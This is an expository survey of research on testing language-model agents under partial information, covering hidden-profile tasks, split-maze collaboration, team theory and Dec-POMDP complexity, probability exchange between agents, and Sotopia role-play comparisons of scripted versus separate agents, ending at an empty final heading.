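# Evaluating language-model agents under partial information

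## What partial information means in an agent test and how the drop is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several steps by sending messages, using tools or making decisions. Researchers have mostly tested these agents by giving them all the information relevant to the task. When agents are deployed, however, a customer, a colleague or another company's agent knows things that they do not. Several studies since 2024 have therefore run the same task with full and with partial information to see how far performance falls and why.

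In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) asked four agents to choose where to evacuate a village. The options are West City, over a bridge; East Town, through a tunnel; and North Hill, by a driveway or on foot. All four agents receive the same seven facts, which make the two towns look comfortable and North Hill look poor, because its school lacks privacy and a mudslide blocks the walking trails. Each agent also receives one fact of its own: the river stands just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a massive fire blocks the truck. The first two of these facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill is therefore the correct choice, but no agent can work that out from its own eight facts.

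Nobody tells the agents that their facts differ. On three tasks of this type, agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose correctly 0.8% of the time before talking, 23.3% of the time after talking, and 73.3% of the time when each had all the facts from the start. It is still unclear whether the gap between 23.3% and 73.3% comes from a basic obstacle for such agents or from a weakness that better models, training and communication rules will remove.

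### Who knows what

Information asymmetry means that the parties to an interaction know different things. In these tests, a language model "knows" a fact if it is in the text the model receives. The seven facts about the village that every agent starts with are shared information, while the fact about the dam is private information because only one agent starts with it.

The asymmetry can involve goals, secrets and personality as well as facts about the world, as it does in *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024). *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies a related distinction from game theory to language models. Players have complete information when each knows what the others can do and stand to gain, and incomplete information when some of that is private. This affects how to interpret the results, because an agent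 that knows about the dam has every reason to mention it, while a buyer has good reason not to reveal the highest price they would pay.

Partners who are willing to cooperate still need common ground, meaning what the parties know and know each other to know, including how they refer to things. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents half a maze map each and recorded a case where this common ground was missing. One agent wrote positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The mismatch did not show at once because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same either way. The agent with the fact about the dam also needs a little theory of mind, which is the ability to reason about what another party knows, believes or wants. It needs only enough to consider that the others may not have heard the fact. In *CRAFT*, Nath,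 VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) try to score such abilities separately. Their agents build a 3D structure from partial views, and the scoring distinguishes errors in spatial grounding, in modelling the partner's mind and in communicating.

### Loss that talking could prevent

Partial information can lower a score because no party can obtain the missing fact. This loss is unavoidable, since even the best possible agent could only guess. The loss is avoidable when the parties together hold all the facts and one of them could have asked for or shared the fact that was missing.

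In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a game in which a loss in performance can be avoidable or unavoidable. Two players sort objects into four bins. A set of rules (these two objects go in the same row, that one goes in this bin) allows exactly one arrangement, and the rules are split so that neither player can finish alone. If the players can talk, they can get all the information they need. If they can't, they have to guess some placements, even though the other player holds the missing rules. Whether a loss is avoidable therefore depends on whether the players can communicate, as well as on what they know between them.

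Most tests of agents under partial information aim to measure avoidable loss, and the careful ones include a check that the loss can be avoided. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) starts from contracts, financial filings, medical papers and code, and reduces each problem to a minimal set of facts. Model-based checks establish that the whole set supports the right decision and that removing any single fact leaves the decision unsupported. A team whose members hold the whole set between them therefore has enough information to make the right decision.

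Limits on message length make it harder to tell how much of the drop comes from the agents. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments on legal documents, teams running on GPT-5.5 succeeded 55.3% of the time with messages of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 78.6% with 128, with no further gain at 256. Some of the loss at 32 tokens presumably comes from the limit rather than the agents. Li and colleagues told their agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may also have affected their scores.

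A good score can also mislead, because agents can succeed without sharing information. Some of Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned models won more than 81% of their games with communication switched off, by guessing and repeating memorised patterns of moves.

### Four comparisons, and what else changes

In the full-information condition of a test, which some authors call omniscient, the model sees everything relevant to the task. In the partial-information condition, each agent sees only part of it. Researchers compare the two conditions in four main ways, each of which also changes something other than the information.

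One way to measure the drop is to have a single model write every part in a conversation, then give the parts to separate agents and compare the scores, as Zhou and colleagues did with role-played characters. The single model controls both sides and writes the whole dialogue in one pass, in the third person. The separate agents write turn by turn in the first person, take longer turns, and can leave a negotiation. Any of these differences could lower the separate agents' scores.

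Zhou and colleagues therefore added a condition with separate agents who can also see each other's goals and secrets. Comparing them with separate agents who see only their own keeps the number of speakers, the turn-taking and the point of view fixed. Of the four designs, this one best isolates the effect of partial information, but the added information still lengthens the prompt, and agents with nothing to find out may have shorter conversations. It also changes bargaining tasks, since a seller who can read the buyer's target price has little reason to bargain in the ordinary way.

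The most common comparison sets a team against a pooled single-agent baseline, in which one model receives all the information held by the team's members. (The 73.3% for the evacuation-type tasks is effectively such a baseline, because agents with all the facts voted before any discussion.) If the single model were an ideal reasoner, no team could beat it, because messages derived from the facts cannot contain more information about the answer than the facts do. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) derives this limit on messages from a standard inequality of information theory. Real models can fall short of the ideal, for instance when the pooled text is very long.

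Here the other differences bias the comparison in opposite directions. Teams use more computation, which favors them. *PACE* (2026) gives a hypothetical example: three agents each read a 400-token task and write 100 tokens, then reread the task along with their two partners' messages and write another 100. The team uses 3,600 tokens, 7.2 times the 500 used by one model answering once. If the team scores higher, the extra attempts may be the only reason.

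*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides data among 2 to 100 agents and counts a task as successful only if every agent submits the right answer. This rule makes success harder for larger teams, even if each agent is just as accurate. If each agent is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a team of ten succeeds about 60% of the time and a team of fifty about 8%. *Silo-Bench* also enlarges the problem in proportion to the team, so a raw fall in success between 5 and 50 agents combines the effects of team size and problem size.

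In the maze study, the solo and paired runs differ in more ways. Paired agents must agree on each move, can make only one move at a time, and have to stop talking after 50 turns. The solo model writes out its route as a list of coordinates and can then review it. For the pairs, a grading model has to extract the route from free conversation, and it sometimes makes mistakes. The failed runs by pairs of gpt-5 on the standard mazes turned out to be parsing faults. Davidson and colleagues checked the obvious explanations for failure and found that conversations typically ended within 20 to 40 messages, the median message was under 100 tokens, and few failures came from hitting the turn limit.

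A middle condition helps more than any such check. Davidson and colleagues also gave one model both half-maps. The drop from a whole map to two halves measures the effect of having to combine information, and any further drop with two agents measures the effect of working with a partner, including the agreement rule. Park and colleagues also used a middle condition, in which a team held the key facts instead of one model. Across eight models, success fell by 22.9 points in that condition and by a further 19.9 points when team members had to find those facts in source documents. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown a drop of 42.8 points, which researchers might well have attributed entirely to communication.

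The remaining design compares giving a model the whole task at once with revealing it over time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user, a language model playing the human, reveal at most one piece per turn. Early in the conversation the assistant can't know the missing pieces unless it asks, but by the end it has them all, so a wrong final answer is avoidable. The gradual version also changes the wording, lengthens the text, and has the assistant read its own earlier answers. It allows several attempts, because the conversation stops as soon as an answer is correct, and this should make the drop look smaller than it is.

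Laban and colleagues controlled for the wording by giving models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instruction, so rewording explains little of the drop. However, three of the smaller models kept only 86 to 92% of their original scores.

### Gap, relative loss and chance

Suppose a model scores 90% with full information and 60% with partial information. Three figures describe the same drop:

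- The performance gap is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points.
- The relative loss is 1 − 60/90 = 33%, meaning that a third of the successes have gone. Liu and colleagues use this measure under the name "relative coordination cost".
- If the task is a choice among four options, guessing gives 25%. Only the part above 25% reflects any ability, which leaves 65 points with full information and 35 with partial. The loss of above-chance performance is 1 − 35/65 = 46%.

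Measuring a drop in points or as a share of the original score can reverse a ranking. In Laban and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic problems and from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries. The arithmetic drop is larger in points, 21.0 against 13.2, but smaller in relative terms, 23% against 50%. The same study reports both a 25-point drop, from 90% to 65%, and an average drop of 39%, though a fall from 90% to 65% is a relative loss of only 28%. The 39% averages the relative losses task by task, so a low-scoring task counts as much as a high-scoring one. Drops in points are biased the other way, because a weak model has less room to fall and can look robust.

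Correcting for chance fails when the shared facts point to a wrong option, as in the evacuation problem (psychologists call this a hidden profile). Guessing among three options would give 33%, yet GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.8% before discussion. That pre-discussion score is a better baseline. Discussion raised the agents' score by 22.5 points, which is 31% of the 72.5-point gap between the baseline and the score with full information.

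The score depends on what counts as success. Davidson and colleagues give partial credit for progress through the maze, so a pair that stops two steps from the goal earns 0.75 if the shortest route has eight steps. Pairs of gpt-4.1-mini averaged 0.39 on that scale and 0.01 when only a complete route counted. Li and colleagues' test can be scored by the share of agents that choose correctly or by whether a majority does. When they prompted GPT-4.1 agents to be very argumentative, the share was 25.8% and the majority was never right.

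### How the choice of tasks sets the baseline

Researchers usually select their test tasks deliberately. To build the 65-task HiddenBench, Li and colleagues generated 200 candidates and kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with only their own part, before any discussion. This left 57 tasks, and the other eight came from other sources. Park and colleagues used a looser filter, requiring GPT-5.5 to solve every problem at least once when it had all the facts. Davidson and colleagues chose a maze size that most models can solve alone.

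There is good reason to exclude tasks that a model fails even with full information, because they cannot show how much dividing the information lowers performance. But this filter also affects the size of the gap. Suppose a model scores 90% with full information and 60% with partial information on half the tasks, and 10% either way on the other half. Over the whole set it scores 50% and 35%, a gap of 15 points. Dropping the hard half doubles the gap to 30 points, although the model's behaviour is the same. The relative loss, which is the gap divided by the full-information score, rises only from 30% to 33%, which is a reason to prefer it when comparing studies with different filters.

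HiddenBench filters its generated tasks by GPT-4.1's accuracy with both full and partial information, so before discussion the model scores at least 60 points below its full-information accuracy. The informative measure on these tasks is how much of that gap discussion closes. Because the filter uses GPT-4.1's results, it favors tasks that suit that model, and a borderline task can pass on a lucky run. Other models' full-information accuracy on the set ranged from 43.5% to 98.1%. The 20% upper limit on partial-information accuracy also removes every problem that an agent could mostly solve with what it already has. Such problems are common in ordinary work, so the gap on a set filtered this way poorly predicts the average drop in use.

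## What theory says about acting on divided information

Economists and computer scientists studied cooperation under divided information long before language models existed. Their theorems apply to any kind of agent, so they help to distinguish losses that a better model could avoid from limits that apply to every model.

### One payoff, many observers

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams in the 1960s and early 1970s. In their theory, a team is a group of decision makers who share a goal but act on different information (Groves, 1973, *Incentives in Teams*).

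Suppose the state of the world s is random. Member i sees only an observation yᵢ(s) and follows a policy βᵢ that maps each possible observation to an action. Every member receives the same payoff u, which depends on s and on all the members' actions. The problem is to choose the policies β₁, …, βₙ together, before anyone observes anything, to maximize the expected payoff E[u(β₁(y₁(s)), …, βₙ(yₙ(s)), s)]. In Groves's version, a policy also specifies what to tell the others.

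Agents can do better by choosing their policies together, even if they can't communicate while acting. Suppose two people in separate rooms each toss a coin and guess how the other's coin fell, and they win only if both guess right. If they guess at random, they win a quarter of the time. If they agree beforehand that each will guess whatever their own coin shows, they win whenever the coins match, which is half the time. They can't do better without talking, because each person's guess is right only half the time. With a phone line, they would always win. A pair that guesses at random therefore loses 50 percentage points because it can't communicate and another 25 because its policies are bad.

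Language-model agents rarely choose their policies together in this way. Their policies come from training and the prompt, and nothing guarantees that these policies fit each other.

The theory also assumes a common payoff. Groves studied what happens without one, when a manager whose pay depends on one division's results may gain by sending head office false information. The evacuation problem is a team problem because it has a common payoff, but a sale between a buyer and a seller is not.

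### Planning over several steps

Agents that use tools and exchange messages act repeatedly, and each action can change the situation. The usual model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), define it for two agents with these parts:

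- a finite set of states S, with a starting state s₀;
- a set of actions for each agent, A₁ and A₂;
- the probability P(s, a₁, a₂, s′) of moving from state s to s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂;
- a reward R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), which the agents share;
- a set of observations for each agent, Ω₁ and Ω₂, and the probability O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂) that one agent then sees o₁ and the other o₂;
- the number of steps T.

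A policy δᵢ maps everything agent i has observed to its next action. In an earlier version of the paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman give the example of two robots pushing a box. Communicating takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so each needs a rule for what to do between messages, when its only new information comes from its own sensors.

Bernstein and colleagues study how hard it is to decide whether any pair of policies can reach a given expected total reward when there are fewer steps than states. For a single controller who sees the full state, an algorithm can answer the equivalent question in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a single controller with a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough, though polynomial time probably isn't. For two agents it is NEXP-complete,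 so no polynomial-time method exists, and under a standard conjecture the worst cases take more than exponential time. This is true even if the two agents' observations together always reveal the exact state, so the extra difficulty comes from dividing the information, not from missing information.

If two agents each have two possible observations and two actions, and act for five steps, each can face 31 histories. That allows 2³¹ (about two billion) policies per agent and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies. A single controller also has a huge number of policies, but it can pick the best action after each history separately. With two agents, the best action after one history depends on what the partner would do after every history it might have had, so the choices can't be made separately.

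The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a problem for two agents. Each agent receives one location on an enormous grid and names a tile to put there. They lose points if the tiles could not both belong to one valid tiling. They can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid, and finding one is the hard part. If they could compare locations first, they would only need two tiles that fit each other.

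Free communication removes the extra difficulty in general. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that the team's problem is then PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single controller with a partial view. The difficulty remains, though, when each message carries a penalty. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied.

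### How much the agents have to tell each other

Communication complexity counts only messages, not the work of planning. Yao (1979), in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, imagined two people who each hold a number and want to compute something that depends on both. The complexity of the task is the smallest number of bits they must exchange. They need only one bit to find out whether the sum of their numbers is odd, because one person can tell the other whether their own number is odd.

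Suppose two agents each hold a thousand different whole numbers between one and a million. They can find the largest number overall if one agent sends its maximum and the other replies with the larger of the two maxima. Each message takes 20 bits, for a total of 40. If both agents must write out the combined sorted list, each needs all of the other's numbers, which takes about 11,400 bits in each direction even with the most compact encoding.

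How much agents must communicate can depend as much on who speaks first as on the task. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe an agent that needs one yes-or-no entry from a manual that another agent holds. If the manual has 1,024 entries and its holder must speak without knowing which one is needed, a reliable message takes on the order of a thousand bits. If the agent that needs the entry asks first, the question takes 10 bits and the answer takes one.

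Liu and colleagues used this theory to sort the tasks in *Silo-Bench* into levels. For a global maximum, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents. For a distributed sort in which every agent must submit the complete list, it can grow with the square of the number of agents. The results partly follow this order. Teams running on DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 62% of the tasks at the level that needs the fewest messages and 12% at the level that needs the most.

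Results at the middle level fit the theory less well. Its tasks include running totals, which agents can compute by passing a figure along a line, and the number of messages again grows only in proportion to the size of the team. Yet teams of 50 agents running on GPT-OSS-120B lost 80 to 100% of the single agent's success at both the middle and top levels. This may be partly because passing a figure along a line takes many steps in sequence, and a mistake at any step spoils the rest.

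### Why hardness does not explain the evacuation failures

The NEXP result can't explain why language-model teams fail at the evacuation problem. The theorem concerns how the work of finding an optimal plan grows with problem size in the worst case. The evacuation problem has only eleven short facts and three options, and an adequate plan is obvious. Every agent states all its facts, and then each agent decides. Even if nobody knows which facts are private, this takes 32 short statements, eight from each of the four agents. Each agent then has all the facts, and GPT-4.1 agents with all the facts usually chose correctly on tasks of this type.

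The same argument applies to *TeamGym*, where GPT-5.5 solved every problem at least once when it had all the key facts. Park and colleagues note that team theory usually assumes someone can compute the best policies in advance, which may be infeasible for large problems. But that difficulty doesn't explain their teams' failures, since sharing a short list of facts would have been a good policy.

A proof can establish a limit on what agents can do or show that something is possible. Limits apply to every agent, including future models. For example, no agent can transmit an arbitrary list of a thousand numbers in 40 bits, and no team can beat an ideal reasoner who has all its members' information unless the team gets new information from outside, such as from a tool. The plan of 32 statements proves that success is possible, but only an experiment can show whether GPT-4.1 will actually mention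 the dam.

### Sending a choice or a probability

Agents often can't send all their information, so what they choose to send matters. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a small problem in which sending a recommended action loses information that sending a probability preserves.

Chance draws K bits b₁, …, b_K, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees the odd-numbered bits and Bob the even-numbered ones. Let Sⱼ be the product of the first j bits, so S₁ = b₁, S₂ = b₁b₂ and so on. The correct action is either 1 or 0, and given all the bits it is 1 with probability

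q = 1/2 + α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_K S_K.

The weights α are positive and add up to less than 1/2. With full information, the best choice is 1 if q is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Neither Alice nor Bob can compute q alone, because every product after S₁ combines bits from both. They take turns speaking for K rounds, starting with Alice, and the last message determines the choice.

Suppose they send probabilities. Alice knows b₁ but not b₂. Every later product contains b₂, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so for her those terms average to zero and she reports p₁ = 1/2 + α₁S₁. Bob can work out S₁ from p₁, multiply it by b₂ to get S₂, and report p₂ = p₁ + α₂S₂. Each further round adds one term in the same way. Shi and colleagues prove that the message equals q after K rounds, provided that different sequences of products always give different sums, so that a listener can recover the products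 from the message. After round k, the expected squared error exceeds its full-information value by the sum of the squares of the weights not yet used.

Now suppose each agent sends only the action it currently thinks best. Alice's first message reveals b₁. Bob's belief is then 1/2 + b₁(α₁ + α₂b₂). If α₁ is larger than α₂, the term in parentheses is positive whatever b₂ is, so Bob recommends the same action as Alice. Alice learns nothing about b₂ from his message, so she repeats her own. The second theorem is that when α₁ > α₂, every message repeats the first choice, however long they talk.

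In an example with three rounds, the weights are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the bits are +1, −1 and +1. The products are S₁ = +1, S₂ = −1 and S₃ = −1. Alice reports 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, Bob reports 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, and Alice then reports 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, so they choose 0, which is the best choice with full information. If they exchange actions instead, Alice says 1, Bob says 1 because he believes 0.55, and Alice says 1 again because she still believes 0.70. The table shows all the cases with b₁ = +1, and the cases with b₁ = −1 are their mirror image.

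| b₂ and b₃ | Probabilities sent | Best choice | Action sent in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

With probability 1/4, the agents who exchange actions fail to make the choice that full information supports. This only reduces how often they pick the correct action from 72.5% to 70% on average, because the evidence in that case is almost evenly balanced.

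Alice and Bob fail because Bob uses his one-bit action message to give his honest recommendation. If he used it to tell Alice b₂ instead, she would know everything. A team that chose its policies in advance, as Marschak and Radner assumed, could agree to use the same one-bit messages to encode the raw bits.

Exchanging probabilities can also fail. In another example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse sent. Whichever connector each agent sees, it puts the chance of a match at 50%. These probabilities are accurate, but the agents could exchange them forever and learn nothing. If they named the connectors instead, they would immediately know whether the two matched. The chained problem avoids this failure because each new bit changes the probability.

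The connector case also limits what one can conclude from Robert Aumann's 1976 result about agreement. He proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions must have the same estimate if they both know each other's current estimates, both know that they know them, and so on. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that ideal reasoners with the same starting assumptions can very probably get within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each knows. But the two agents with the connectors agree on 50% from the start and still don't know whether the order is right.

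Combining probabilities is also risky when the agents' evidence overlaps. Suppose the prior chance of a fault is 50%, and two agents each report a 70% chance after reading a sensor that is right 70% of the time. If they read separate sensors that err independently, the combined probability is about 84%. If both read the same sensor, it is still 70%. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proposes a method for pooling forecasts in this way, but acknowledges that language models' knowledge typically overlaps, which makes the pooled forecast overconfident.

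### When a partner can trust a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Actions that it gives a 70% chance of being correct should be correct 70% of the time. In symbols, if p̂ is the forecast and a* is the correct action, then Pr(a* = a | p̂) = p̂(a) for every action a.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement in a conversation. If Bob ignores Alice and always says 50%, he is calibrated in the chained problem, because each action is correct in half of all cases. But when Alice has just said 70%, action 1 is correct 70% of the time, so Bob's 50% is wrong in those cases. Conversation calibration, an idea Collina, Goel and colleagues developed in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), rules this out. In the version that Shi and colleagues use, the first forecast must be calibrated, and each later one must be calibrated among cases with the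 same previous message: Pr(a* = a | p̂ₖ, p̂ₖ₋₁) = p̂ₖ(a).

Shi and colleagues then consider a speaker whose true belief is pₖ but who reports

p̂ₖ = 1/2 + c(pₖ − 1/2) + λ(pₖ₋₁ − 1/2).

A value of c above 1 makes the speaker overconfident, and a value below 1 makes it timid. A positive λ makes the speaker deferential by pulling its report towards what the partner has just said.

With the same three bits, suppose Bob is both timid and deferential, with c = 0.5 and λ = 1. He believes 0.55 but reports 0.50 + 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.725. Alice, who doesn't know about his habits, expects him to report either 0.55 or 0.85, depending on b₂. His 0.725 is closer to 0.85, so she concludes that b₂ is +1. She then adds her own last bit and arrives at 0.95 for action 1 when the right figure is 0.45, so an error of 0.175 in Bob's report has left her nearly certain of the worse choice.

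If she had known c and λ, she could have subtracted the 0.20 that Bob borrowed from her, doubled the remaining 0.025, and recovered his true 0.55. Shi and colleagues prove that a correction learned from past conversations with known answers can undo any consistent bias of this form, as long as c is above zero and there are enough examples. Real models may be less consistent, but in the paper's maze tests a learned correction made language models' stated probabilities more useful to their partners.

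## Role-play experiments: one model writing every character against separate characters

The agents in these theorems exchange short messages about one well-defined question. In ordinary conversation, two people often want different things, and each has to guess what the other wants. Many researchers had simulated social interaction by having one language model write both sides of a dialogue, and the dialogues looked impressive. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that the same models did worse when separate copies each played one character and knew only that character's goals. They concluded that information asymmetry "remains a fundamental challenge for LLM-based agents".

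The data support the narrower claim that private information lowered the scores. Part of the difference between the two kinds of dialogue has other causes, especially in bargaining.

### Sotopia and the three modes

The conversations take place in Sotopia, an environment for testing social skills. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, had GPT-4 generate 40 characters and 90 scenarios, which they checked by hand. Each character has an age, an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Friends, relatives and partners see everything about each other except the secrets. Acquaintances see each other's occupation and public facts, and strangers see none of this information.

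Each character also has a private goal. In one scenario, someone is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90, but neither knows the other's figure. They take turns to speak, gesture, act, do nothing or leave, for at most 20 turns. A model judge, a language model that scores another model's transcript or answer, then rates each character on seven scales. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and relied mainly on the goal score, which runs from 0 to 10 and measures how far the character achieved its goal.

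The experiments used GPT-3.5 and Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B in three modes. In Script mode, one model sees everything and writes both parts. In Agents mode, separate agents keep their goals and secrets private. In Mindreaders mode, separate agents can see each other's goals and secrets.

Each model played five pairs of characters in every scenario, which makes 450 conversations per mode. The table gives the average goal scores. The last column is the share of the gap between Agents and Script that disappears when the agents can read each other's information.

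| Model | Agents | Mindreaders | Script | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 | 89% |

For Mixtral, private information accounts for nearly all of the gap. For GPT-3.5 it accounts for about a third, so most of the advantage of scripts must come from something else.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the experiment with characters who had names but no biographies. GPT-3.5's scores barely changed (6.94 for separate agents and 8.44 for scripts), so the hidden biographies had little effect. The goals, and the facts that came with them, probably mattered most.

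### Finding a mutual friend

Averages over 90 scenarios hide a good deal, so Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at one cooperative task and one competitive task.

In the cooperative task, two strangers, Donovan and Benjamin, meet at a party and try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a list of five friends with their hobbies and employers, and only Jacob is on both lists. The instructions tell them not to simply list names, but they can find Jacob without doing that. Four of Donovan's friends work at Maxim Integrated, and only one of Benjamin's does. If Donovan mentioned the company, Benjamin could reply that he knows a Jacob there, so any failure is avoidable.

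In a script by GPT-3.5, Donovan says he has come to meet new people, then asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob. A character who knew only his own list of friends would have had a one-in-five chance of picking the right one first. The model picked Jacob because it could see both lists.

To check whether this happened regularly, Zhou and colleagues measured how far into each conversation the mutual friend's name first appeared, with 0 for the start and 1 for the end. The average was 0.13 in scripts and 0.39 between separate agents, or roughly the third turn and the eighth in a conversation of 20 turns. An early mention doesn't prove leakage by itself, because an agent can also name the friend early by ignoring the instructions. In one conversation between separate agents, Benjamin listed all five of his friends in his first turn. But the name also came early between Mindreaders, who spoke turn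 by turn like the separate agents and differed from them in what they could see.

The goal scores fit this account. Separate agents running on GPT-3.5 averaged 5.86 on the task and scripts averaged 9.78. Mindreaders scored about as well as scripts, so seeing the other's list was enough to restore most of the score. (The appendix table that holds these figures appears to have its cells in the wrong places. As printed, it gives scripts a large financial gain for finding a mutual friend, where no money changes hands. The figures here follow the order that fits the text of the paper.)

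### Bargaining over a price

In the competitive task, a sale like that of the antique chair, scripts averaged 7.75 and separate agents 2.73. Scripts ended in a deal 94% of the time, against 30% for separate agents, who tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. Mindreaders did significantly worse than scripts, even though they could see each other's target price.

More deals don't necessarily mean better bargaining, since a buyer who always accepts the first price will close every deal but bargain badly. The buyer wants to pay at most $80 for the chair and the seller wants at least $90, so any sale leaves at least one side short of its target. At $85, both miss by $5. Whether the buyer should accept $85 or walk away depends on the price of other chairs, which the scenario doesn't include.

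The judge seems to have scored little beyond whether there was a sale. Suppose that every deal earns s points and every failure to agree earns n. The two averages then give

0.94s + 0.06n = 7.75 for scripts, and 0.30s + 0.70n = 2.73 for separate agents.

The solution is about 8.2 points for a deal and 0.4 for no deal. On these assumptions, the difference in bargaining scores comes entirely from how often the characters agreed, not from the terms they agreed on.

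Some bargaining mistakes aren't caused by missing information. For example, a buyer doesn't need to know anything about the seller to open below their own target price. Yet Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that a GPT-4 buyer with a target of $454 sometimes opened with an offer of exactly $454, after which the price could only go up. Human buyers in the same kind of role opened at $400.

### Training on the scripts

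Because the scripts were so successful, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from them. They wrote 269 new scenarios, had GPT-3.5 produce scripts for five pairs of characters in each, and kept 1,252 complete episodes. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on these episodes and had it play single characters again.

Each script was turned into training examples that match what a separate agent sees. The input contains the scene, the speaker's own goal and the conversation so far, and the model learns to produce the speaker's next line.

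| GPT-3.5 | Agents | Fine-tuned agents | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal score, all scenarios | 6.95 | 7.93 | 8.44 |
| Goal score, mutual friend | 5.86 | 6.00 | 9.78 |
| Goal score, bargaining | 2.73 | 7.60 | 7.75 |
| Bargains ending in a deal | 30% | 93% | 94% |

Fine-tuning made the agents sound much more natural. Before fine-tuning, human raters clearly preferred the scripts to the separate agents' long, repetitive turns. Afterwards, the agents averaged 15 words per turn, and the raters' remaining preference for the scripts was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). But with only 30 judgements per comparison, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

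The agents barely improved at finding a mutual friend because their training examples left out information that was available to the model writing the dialogue. When the scripted Donovan asks about Jacob, the model that wrote the line had access to both friend lists, but the training example contains only Donovan's. Nothing in it distinguishes Jacob from the other four friends. From many such examples, a model can learn at most to name somebody early. In one conversation, the fine-tuned Donovan asks about Chris, whom Benjamin doesn't know, and then tries Demetrius.

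Bargaining improved because agreeing to a deal doesn't require any hidden information, so an agent that has learned to say yes can do so with any partner. The arithmetic above supports this explanation. With deals in 93% of conversations, it predicts a score of 7.67 for the fine-tuned agents, and they scored 7.60. Evidence that they got better prices, or still refused bad offers, would be needed to show that they had learned to bargain.

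### Other differences between the modes

Mindreaders scored higher than ordinary separate agents, by 0.50 points with GPT-3.5 and 0.81 with Mixtral. Both converse in the same way, so private information by itself affects performance, at least according to the judge.

The Mindreader results don't explain all of the scripts' advantage, and a difference in the prompts may account for some of the rest. Separate agents and Mindreaders both get a note that they may leave if the conversation makes them uncomfortable, they find it uninteresting or they lose patience. The scriptwriter's instructions list leaving as a possible action but give no reasons for it. The note may have caused some of the failed bargains.

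Writing a whole conversation at once also makes the participants more collaborative. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, tested this in conversations where no participant had private information. For their benchmark, CoCoEval, they took 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates and had a model write the next 30 turns for all the participants, either one turn at a time or all at once. A model judge rated how collaborative the participants were from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1's conversations scored 8.6 when it wrote one turn at a time and 9.7 when it wrote all 30 at once, while the real conversations scored 5.7.

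The difference grew much larger when Kamoi and colleagues asked for less agreeable characters. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of ten behaviours, such as interrupting, evading a question and refusing to drop a disagreement, and told it to include them about as often as the preceding conversation did. When the model wrote one turn at a time, it overused these behaviours so much that the score fell to 1.3. When it wrote all 30 turns at once, the instruction had little effect and the score was still 9.4. The advantage of scripts in bargaining may therefore owe a lot to how a model writes a complete dialogue, regardless of what it knows about the characters.

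A shared plan can also improve the dialogue. In *Wizard of Shopping* (2025), human raters compared shopping dialogues that GPT-4 wrote in one pass with dialogues between separate customer and seller agents. The single-pass dialogues averaged between 4.2 and 4.8 on four measures of quality, and the interactive ones between 2.9 and 3.4. *Wizard of Shopping* attributes the difference to the plan for the whole conversation, which only the single writer could see. Such a plan includes information about what will happen next, which no real customer or seller has.

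### The judge and the age of the models

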